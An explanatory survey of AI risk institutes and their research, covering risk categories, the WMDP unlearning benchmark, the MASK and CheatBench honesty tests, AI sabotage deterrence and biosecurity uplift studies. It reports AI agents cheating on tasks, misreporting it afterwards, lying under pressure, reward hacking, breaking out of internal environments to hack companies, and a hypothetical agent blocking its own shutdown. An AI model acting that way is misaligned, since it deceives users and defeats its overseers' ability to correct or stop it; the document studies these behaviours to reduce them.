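# Research institutes that study AI risks: what they focus on and how they try to reduce them

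## What these institutes study and how they came about

An AI risk institute is an organisation that studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and tries to make that harm less likely or less severe. Some study only this, while others, such as the RAND Corporation in the United States or the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), are much older research bodies that added AI to a long list of subjects. The term excludes the safety teams inside AI companies, which do much of the same research but answer to the firm whose product they are testing. The distinction is not always clear, since Shanghai AI Laboratory both builds models and studies their risks.

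Governments run some of these institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. University centres do slower and often more theoretical work. Think tanks such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI write mainly for policymakers, while independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research examine the models that companies build. Campaigning nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute combine research with public pressure for particular laws. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, drew on many of these kinds of institute. Its writing group included people from Oxford, Stanford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Apollo Research, and the UK AI Security Institute supplied most of the secretariat.

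### Origins

The oldest institute devoted to AI risks is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in the United States in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first aimed to speed up the development of advanced AI, but within a few years it had turned to studying how such a system could go wrong.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. AI was not its main concern at first. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the early group had three salaried researchers besides the director and worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg was on the staff, and he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early or loses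 its long-term potential. The chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), and the institute hired technical AI safety researchers while he was writing it.

Much of the research on loss of control still rests on two claims that the Oxford group worked out in those years. The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence does not guarantee good aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different aims would have reasons to take some of the same dangerous steps, such as resisting being switched off. These were philosophical arguments, and nobody then had a system capable enough to test them on. The group also modelled a race between AI projects in which a winner-takes-all prize pushes competitors to rush.

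A related institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), opened at Cambridge in 2012. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, until then an administrator at the Oxford institute, became its founding executive director. CSER divides the catastrophic risks of advanced AI into accidents (safety) and misuse (security). It also says that groups competing to build such systems first could set off an arms race.

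In 2017 the Oxford institute held a workshop on how people might use AI to do harm. Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the result, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in February 2018. Its 26 authors came from 14 institutions, including both university institutes, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and the Center for a New American Security (a defence think tank). Two of them, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The paper sorted the threats into digital, physical and political ones and set out a research agenda. Its recommendations were deliberately general, as the Future of Life Institute's *How to Prepare for Malicious AI* (2018) explains. For instance, the paper recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, and that researchers let the possibility of misuse influence what they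 study. Much of the paper was forecasting, and the digital part has held up well, since Bengio and colleagues record that criminal groups and state-associated attackers now use general-purpose AI in their operations.

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which once had about 40 staff, closed on 16 April 2024. Allan Dafoe had joined in 2017 to set up its governance programme, which grew into its largest team and left the university in 2021 as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. By then, the Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty and said that AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and specialised academic centres now work on the topics it had started with.

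Governments came to the subject late. In November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and that month Britain and the United States each announced an institute to test advanced models. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first edition appeared in January 2025.

### Five kinds of risk

By the late 2010s most analysts divided AI risk into misuse and accidents. Misuse, or malicious use, is harm that a person causes on purpose using an AI system, for example by faking a video of a politician. An accident is unintended harm caused by faulty design, training, testing or use, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that analysts who use these categories consider only the last step before the harm: the person who misused the technology, or the system that failed.

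Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third category, structural risk, which is harm that arises from how AI changes incentives, competition or dependence, without a single guilty person or faulty system. They compare it to the European railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies. On one reading, which historians still dispute, this helped bring on the First World War, although the trains ran exactly as designed. They also give an AI example from nuclear deterrence. If AI made missile submarines much easier to track, a state might doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike and so feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. A war could follow even if no AI system took part in it. They concede that it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

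The categories are separate because they call for different remedies. People can try to prevent misuse by changing a malicious person's motives or cutting off their access, while preventing accidents takes more careful engineers and better tests. Neither approach helps much when the danger would be the same whoever was in charge. For those cases, Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to regulation, shared norms and agreements between states.

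Two more categories are useful today. A security breach is theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to an AI system, its weights or the computers it runs on. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Stealing them avoids much of the cost of developing a leading system from scratch, which is now hundreds of millions of dollars. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them and cannot readily be corrected or stopped. This has its own category, separate from accidents, because the usual response to an accident, noticing the fault and fixing it, fails.

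### A water utility as an example

Suppose a city's water utility lets an AI agent control its pumps, valves and chemical dosing. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. An attacker then uses a stolen staff password to order the agent to overdose the water supply with chemicals. This is misuse, because the agent does what it is told.

On another day, a sensor drifts and the agent reads the chlorine level as too low, so it keeps adding more. The result is the same for the people drinking the water, but this time it is an accident. A second sensor might have prevented it.

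In a security breach, thieves could copy the agent's weights from a server without disrupting the water supply. They could then remove whatever training made the model refuse dangerous orders, and practise attacks on their own copy for as long as they like.

Loss of control could occur if the utility told the agent to keep the supply running without interruption. If engineers then tried to shut the agent down for maintenance, it might treat the shutdown as an interruption, block the command and keep running.

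In the structural case, the danger builds up without anything going wrong at this utility. Every utility in the country buys the same model because it is the cheapest, and over ten years the staff who knew how to work the valves by hand retire. Each purchase was sensible, but together they mean that one flawed update can stop the water across the country.

### Where the categories overlap

Real cases usually fall into more than one category of risk. A theft of weights, for example, usually matters because of the misuse that follows. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure internal environments, which is both a loss of control and a security breach.

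Accidents often have structural causes too. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that later investigations showed the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned emergency braking off because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors, at a time when the new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the project. Less pressure on the engineers might have helped, as might better engineers. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that structural risk overlaps with misuse and accident. Reserving the term for cases where structural causes are "especially important" leaves its boundary vague.

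A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed negligent but unintended harm between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that, at least for products, calling harm an accident does not excuse anyone, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. His usage is more practical because it allows for liability without proof of intent.

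Weaponisation, the use of AI to help make, aim or operate weapons, also fits more than one category of risk. It is clearly misuse when a terrorist does it, but an army may be acting lawfully, and the danger may then come from an accident or from the pressure on its rivals to keep up.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has three main categories, and the five kinds of risk fit into them unevenly.

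| Kind of risk | Place in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use: criminal activity, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Accident | Malfunctions: reliability |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions: loss of control |
| Structural risk | Systemic risks: labour markets, human autonomy |
| Security breach | No category of its own |

Bengio and colleagues treat poor cybersecurity as a "risk factor", a condition that makes other harms more likely, because it could help malicious actors obtain a system and misuse it. This classification makes sense for counting harms. But an institute that advises on guarding data centres has reason to count thefts separately, because the guards, locks and access rules it recommends have little to do with how a thief would later use the model.

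Their definition of loss of control is also stricter. It covers systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", so a water agent that blocked one shutdown command before engineers unplugged it would not qualify. In February 2026, before the break-ins that Hiscott and colleagues describe, they judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for such a scenario. They also mention a passive form, in which people rely on AI so heavily that human control erodes. This form is hard to tell apart from structural risk.

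The 2026 edition focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition included. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, is broader, covering human rights, democracy, the environment and child safety.

### How researchers test for these risks

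Much of the evidence about particular models comes from a few kinds of test. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For the water agent, one might check whether the agent stops mid-task when ordered to. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system or try to misuse it to find weaknesses that a fixed list of questions would miss. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet. Researchers can measure it by giving the same task to two groups, only one of which has the model. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its output.

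Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. Models can also increasingly tell a test from real use, so an agent might obey the order to stop only because it recognises the exercise. Some risks cannot be found by testing a single model. Examining the water agent, for example, would not reveal that every other utility had bought it too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join the engineers in studying questions of that sort.

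The ten cases below cover all five kinds of risk. SecureBio works on biological misuse and SIPRI on military AI, while Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the AI Incident Database deal with accidents. RAND has studied model theft, and METR and Apollo Research look for signs of loss of control. The government bodies and the Chinese institutes work on several kinds of risk. The AI Now Institute focuses on the power of AI companies and on harms already happening, much of which is structural. The Center for AI Safety sorts catastrophic risks into four categories of its own.

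## The Center for AI Safety and its four kinds of catastrophic risk

Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, in 2022. It does its own research, trains other researchers and advises policymakers. According to its *About us* page, it also runs a computing cluster that supports about 20 research labs.

The centre became widely known in May 2023, when it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 600 researchers and public figures signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement didn't explain how AI might cause extinction or how to prevent it, which made it easy to sign for people who agreed on little else. It is good evidence that experts were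 worried, but not of why. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), published three weeks later, gave the reasons.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Research* page says the centre does not pursue research that makes a model safer only by making it more capable in general. Hendrycks and colleagues explain why with the example of training a model to satisfy its users. This makes toxic language rarer, but it also makes the model better at planning and writing code, which helps anyone who wants to misuse it. They want researchers to measure safety and capability together and to look for safety gains that greater capability alone would not bring. The centre does publish capability tests, such as *Humanity's Last Exam*. A test does not improve a model by itself, although a hard one gives developers a target.

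The 2023 overview sorts catastrophic risks by cause. Malicious use is intentional. The AI race is a structural risk, in which competition pushes everyone towards unsafe choices. Organisational risks cover accidents at AI companies and leaks or thefts of their models. Rogue AIs are AIs that people lose control of. Hendrycks and colleagues say that some of their scenarios are more likely than others and that some could not happen together, but they do not estimate how likely each is.

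### Malicious use and the WMDP benchmark

When many people have a powerful technology, any one of them could cause a disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues apply this mainly to pandemics. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and equipment to create a new pathogen, and argue that if AI assistants gave many times more people the skills, the risk would grow in proportion. This argument holds only if lack of skill is what stops most would-be attackers.

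"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" also describes a 2022 experiment with an AI system for discovering drugs. Researchers changed the system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and within six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. These were only computer designs, and someone would still have had to work out how to make them.

Their remedies include strict access controls on AI built for biology and identity checks on customers who want to use dangerous capabilities. A developer would have to show that a model posed minimal risk of catastrophe before releasing its weights, and would be legally liable for harm it could have prevented. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a government afraid of terrorists might overcorrect by adopting mass surveillance and restricting AI to a trusted few, who could then use it to stay in power.

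Another remedy is to remove dangerous knowledge from general-purpose models, which requires a way to measure that knowledge. The questions in a public test could themselves teach an attacker something, so Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used proxy questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Each multiple-choice question covers something near the dangerous knowledge, such as an earlier step, a neighbouring topic or one component of many. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed any that an expert considered sensitive. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop. The version published at the machine learning conference ICML has 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, down from 4,157 in the first release.

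A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score is weaker evidence that it could help, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan. Li and colleagues also checked whether the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the two models they tested scored about as well on these as on the public ones.

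They then tried unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses a body of knowledge. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, so a user who tricks the model past its refusals can still reach it. Their method works on activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a text. They compared the activations for two prompts, one telling the model that it was a novice in a hazardous subject and the other that it was an expert. The difference gave them a direction that stands for not knowing the subject. They then retrained the model to make this quantity as small as possible:

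L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget measures how far the model's activations on hazardous texts are from its original activations shifted in the novice direction. L_retain measures how far its activations on ordinary Wikipedia text have moved from the original ones. α sets how much weight the researchers give to preserving everything else.

The table gives the results in the first release as percentages of correct answers. Guessing would score 25%. MMLU is a broad exam of general knowledge.

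| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, after | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi-34B, before | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Yi-34B, after | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

The model's scores on the dangerous subjects fell almost to the level of guessing, and its general knowledge declined slightly. But its scores also dropped sharply on introductory virology and computer security, subjects that doctors and network defenders need. Li and colleagues suggest giving approved users, such as virologists, the full model and everyone else the unlearned one. They did not apply the method to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss.

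Their own evidence that the removal lasts was encouraging but limited. An automated attack quickly extracted answers from the original model but produced only gibberish from the unlearned one after more than seven hours. However, they tried it on only one question per subject. Later findings are mixed. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reports no recovery in the one model where its first test could run properly. It also cites researchers who recovered knowledge from a model treated with RMU, the form of the method in the ICML version.

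Li and colleagues had in mind models that stay on a company's servers, where the company decides what to remove before anyone gets access. Unlearning is a much weaker safeguard for an open-weight model, because an attacker with a copy can keep trying to recover what was removed.

Researchers still use WMDP to compare unlearning methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents a method that lowers WMDP scores further than RMU does and keeps slightly more general knowledge. The method was tested on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, which are much smaller than frontier models, so it is unclear whether it would work on those. The centre has also worked with SecureBio on the Virology Capabilities Test.

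### The AI race and Superintelligence Strategy

An AI race can cause a disaster even if nobody wants one. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who think they would have a 10% chance of losing control of more autonomous weapons, but a 99% chance of losing a war if they held back. Each side may find the 10% risk worth taking, though both would be safer if neither took it. Companies face a similar problem when a careful firm loses business to a faster one. The 2023 overview calls failure to stop such races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

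One hazard is a "flash war". In the 2010 Flash Crash, trading algorithms reacted to each other and wiped about a trillion dollars off share values within minutes, though the market recovered quickly. If rival armies let computers retaliate automatically, a false alarm could similarly start an exchange of attacks before anyone could step in.

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that competition acts like natural selection and will favour selfish AI systems. This argument is less convincing because they define selfishness so broadly that a program which puts people out of work counts as selfish even if it has no concept of a person. A system could be selfish in that sense without any tendency to deceive people or resist being switched off.

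To reduce the dangers of an AI race, "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" proposes safety rules that bind every company, international agreements with verification, and a commitment that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons. It also suggests that countries might eventually develop advanced AI in a single joint project, much as they share the particle physics laboratory CERN.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) relies much less on cooperation. Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. In the Center for AI Safety's summary, the plan is for states to deter one another from reckless projects, keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from rogue actors, and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armies. Keeping such AI from rogue actors depends heavily on guarding chips and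 model weights.

Deterrence is the most original part. The authors call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A state that first built superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, might use it to dominate its rivals. It might also lose control of it. Either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival.
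2. The rivals would therefore rather sabotage the project than let it succeed.
3. They could find out about it in time, because it would need huge data centres and many staff, and states can spy on both.
4. They could also stop it, first with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and in the last resort by bombing the data centres.
5. Since every state knows this, none has good reason to make a bid for dominance.

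Unlike mutual assured destruction, which threatens punishment after an attack, this strategy threatens to stop a project before it finishes, so a state has to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that states would know this. A state could miss a rival's breakthrough and act too late, or imagine one and attack for nothing. Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that sabotage may only delay a project that its owners can restart, whereas a nuclear reply is almost certain to be devastating. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could also start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

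Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence can work without perfect information, and that states can make it more stable by discussing which steps they would not tolerate. The original strategy also recommends building data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. These are reasonable answers on observability, but they do less to address escalation, because even if the first strike killed fewer people, the attacked country would not know where the strikes would end.

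The third part of the strategy, competitiveness, is hard to reconcile with the 2023 overview, which warned that when every side advances its weapons, no side gains much and all are in more danger. They are compatible only if deterrence is strong enough to limit the competition. In May 2026 the Center for AI Safety published another paper on deterrence, *AI Deterrence by Betrayal*, about the possibility that a rival could turn a country's or company's own AI agents against it.

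### Organisational risks

An AI company can have a serious accident even with no malicious user and little competition. Hendrycks and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complex systems because nobody can foresee every way the parts will interact. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, for instance, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that a valve was closed.

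In their AI example, OpenAI researchers tidying up code accidentally flipped the sign of the reward for a model they were training to write helpful, uplifting text. The model learned the opposite and produced hateful and sexually explicit text overnight, with nobody there to stop it. The mistake did no lasting damage, but it might with a more capable system.

Some accidents will happen anyway, so the remedies are meant to keep them from growing into catastrophes. Hendrycks and colleagues want outside red teams, gradual releases and a chief risk officer who reviews decisions to train or deploy a model. Before training began, the company would have to give positive evidence that its plans were safe. They also want layers of different safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. At least 30% of a company's research scientists would work on safety, though they give no calculation for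 that figure.

These proposals are harder to turn into a benchmark than the rest of the scheme because the benchmark would have to test a company. An outsider can ask a model thousands of questions but can rarely find out whether a company's risk officer has the power to delay a release.

Hendrycks and colleagues add that a race can make these failures more likely, for example when a company saves money on security and someone steals its model. Better security would help prevent such thefts, whatever one thinks about the race.

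### Rogue AIs, MASK and CheatBench

The risk from rogue AIs comes from the system's own aims. The simplest mechanism is proxy gaming, in which the system finds a way to get a reward without doing the job. This happens because developers can rarely specify exactly what they want, so they reward something measurable that usually goes with it. In 2016, OpenAI trained an AI to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. The AI found a spot where it could hit the same three targets repeatedly, while crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race.

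Hendrycks and colleagues add three mechanisms. A system's goals might drift as it adapts, it might seek power because power helps with almost any goal, or it might behave well only while people are watching. They call goal drift the most speculative. Their remedies include keeping AI out of critical infrastructure until developers have shown it is safe, and creating an international off-switch that could deactivate AI systems worldwide. They also call for research on AI honesty, and the centre has since built two related tests. METR and Apollo Research test for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

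A test of honesty has to separate lying from being wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, does this by asking a model about the same fact in two settings. The first uses a neutral question to establish what the model believes. The second gives the model a reason to say something else, for example by having it play a company's publicist who is asked about an embarrassing fact. The model has lied if its answer in the second setting contradicts its belief.

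According to the Center for AI Safety, larger models were more accurate on MASK but no more honest. Most frontier models of the time did well on older tests of truthfulness but still lied often under pressure. These results support the centre's rule about capabilities. They are weaker evidence about rogue AIs, because a model that lies when its instructions push it to is still obeying someone.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when honest work is difficult. Each task makes clear that the user expects honest work, plants a clue that leads to the answer, and defines which act counts as cheating. In one task, the agent enters a tournament where it must use the visual details of a photograph to work out where it was taken. The image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent is allowed to notice this, but trying to read the file counts as cheating.

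Phan and colleagues ran nine agents through ten categories of task, including mathematics, protein design and chess, and averaged the results. They measured one category, sycophancy, differently, by how far an agent shifted a forecast towards the user's opinion. Overall scores ranged from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Even Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematics tasks. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, wrote during a protein-design task that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next command.

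Phan and colleagues also added a short reminder to the instructions. Average scores, rounded to whole per cent, changed as follows:

| Agent | No reminder | "Submit your own work" | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75 | 80 | 59 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | 22 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 16 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 4 | 3 |

A few words nearly solved the problem for GPT-6 Astra but did little for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Agents cheated more often in runs where they voiced a suspicion that someone was testing their honesty (74.6%) than in the other runs (62.3%).

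The percentages are a poor guide to how often agents cheat on work they can do, because several tasks are almost impossible to pass honestly. The program that checks the jigsaw-counting task rejects the correct number of pieces, and the one for protein design accepts only sequences that the researchers planted. These tasks are useful for studying temptation because an honest agent fails them repeatedly. Small changes in the set-up can also affect how often agents cheat. In a separate chess experiment, Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that it no longer required something impossible, and GPT-6 Astra's cheating fell from 90% to 15%.

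*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, another test of agents, found rates of only 0% to 13.9% across 13 models. The rates could be lower because its shortcuts were more ordinary, such as skipping a verification step, or because it included older models.

Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in 2023 that more intelligent systems would be better at gaming their goals. CheatBench's results partly support this. On matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than three newer agents did, and cheated less often even when they found one. But Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer still, had the lowest cheating score of the nine agents, so cheating does not have to rise with capability. Developers who want to reduce cheating will have to look at what agents do, because asking them afterwards is unreliable. In experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, models did not consistently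 admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

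## SecureBio and the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons

SecureBio is a US nonprofit that tries to prevent natural and engineered pandemics. Its AI team measures how much frontier models could help someone misuse biology, and its detection team looks for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. Some of the most important evidence on the risk of AI-assisted biological weapons comes from other groups, including RAND and a laboratory nonprofit called Active Site.

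Many institutes rank biological threats first because of the scale of harm they could cause. Unlike a bomb, a contagious pathogen keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped. Defence also costs far more than attack. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) put the cost of recreating a virus similar to smallpox at as little as $100,000 for a university laboratory, while a vaccine against it could cost more than $1 billion. Most of the relevant science is also dual-use, meaning that the same methods can be used to make vaccines or to cause an outbreak, so a ban would also do harm.

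Biological attacks have been rare and mostly ineffective. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 in a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and more than half of the 36 killed nobody. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use botulinum toxin and failed, which Mouton and colleagues attribute to the cult's poor understanding of the bacterium. The worry is that AI could have given the cult the knowledge it lacked.

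### What an attacker would need

According to SecureBio, causing harm requires blueprints, materials and know-how. Blueprints are knowledge that someone can write down, such as a genetic sequence or a published method. Materials include DNA, cells and equipment. Know-how is harder to define because much of it is hands-on skill that biologists learn from colleagues, such as keeping a culture free of contamination or seeing at a glance that cells are unhealthy.

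A language model can supply written knowledge and explain a difficult paper to someone who would otherwise have given up on it. It cannot ship materials, though it might help a buyer get round the checks on them. Experts disagree most about how much a model can help with hands-on skill. It can suggest what went wrong in a failed experiment from a photograph, but the user still has to do the lab work.

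### RAND's planning exercise

In summer 2023, RAND tested whether language models helped people plan a biological attack. Mouton and colleagues formed 12 teams of three researchers, who played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult and a private military company, in four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

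Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main measure, viability, was the geometric mean of a plan's scores for biology (B) and operations (O):

V = √(B × O)

This lowers the score of a plan that is strong in only one respect. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

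The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and the teams with a model averaged 3.30. A gap of that size would often arise by chance (p = 0.64), and none of the plans was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning a biological attack.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin. With four teams in one group and eight in the other, the exercise could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers also left the models' safeguards on, and one model refused so many questions that its teams went back to searching the web. Those teams' scores therefore reflect how well the safeguards worked as well as the model's knowledge.

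Differences between the teams probably mattered more than access to a model. An extra team skilled at getting round safeguards had the highest score, 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attributed this to diligent reading of academic papers. Its plan also did not go through the final round of judging, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that policymakers should treat the exercise as a guide to better research and not as conclusive. That seems right, and the models used are now more than three years old.

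### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio published with the Center for AI Safety in April 2025, covers the problems that come up in laboratory work, most of which a written plan leaves out. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the team made the questions. It recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate research experience (nearly six on average), many of them at a conference. Sixty-eight of them contributed over 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. Non-experts then tried the questions with a search engine, and the team removed those the non-experts could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image. The test covers methods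 with dual-use potential but leaves out general laboratory technique and some material that SecureBio considered too hazardous.

For comparison, virologists answered questions matched to their specialities. The table shows how the models compare, including two that SecureBio tested in 2026.

| Who took the test | Score (%) | Share of experts outscored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own fields | 22.1 | – |
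| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6 | 81 |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.8 | 94 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 52.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | about 54 | 100 |

The experts' average score looks surprisingly low for people answering questions about their own work. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer represents a consensus among several virologists, and any one virologist will often answer differently. A model trained on the whole literature has learned something closer to the collective view. This is plausible, but it means that the test measures agreement with a panel, which can be wrong. SecureBio has found a few questions on which models consistently disagree with the official answer.

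Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, but not on this one. Still, once models beat every expert on a test, it can no longer show that a model is safe, even if the model scores only 54%. SecureBio has therefore written harder tests, which it keeps private. One of them, World-Class Bio, tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored 68% on it, about nine points more than GPT-5.5.

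Another SecureBio test, *ABC-Bench* (2026), measures whether AI agents can complete tasks, which is harder than answering questions. The agents have to design DNA fragments, get a design past the software that screens DNA orders, and write code for a laboratory robot. Leading agents matched or exceeded human experts.

People do better on such computer work with a model's help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study in which novices tried eight sets of biology tasks on a computer, with no lab work. Those with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet.

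### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps novices in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, paid for it together with two philanthropies, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it.

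The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had the same four-hour introduction to language models, then worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025.

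Participants had five tasks that together represented the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was harmless, and the tasks together did not provide a way to make anything dangerous. Participants were given a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

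The main outcome was whether participants succeeded at all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79. With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

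The secondary results suggest that AI may have helped slightly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group got that far. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated a 1.42-fold benefit on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

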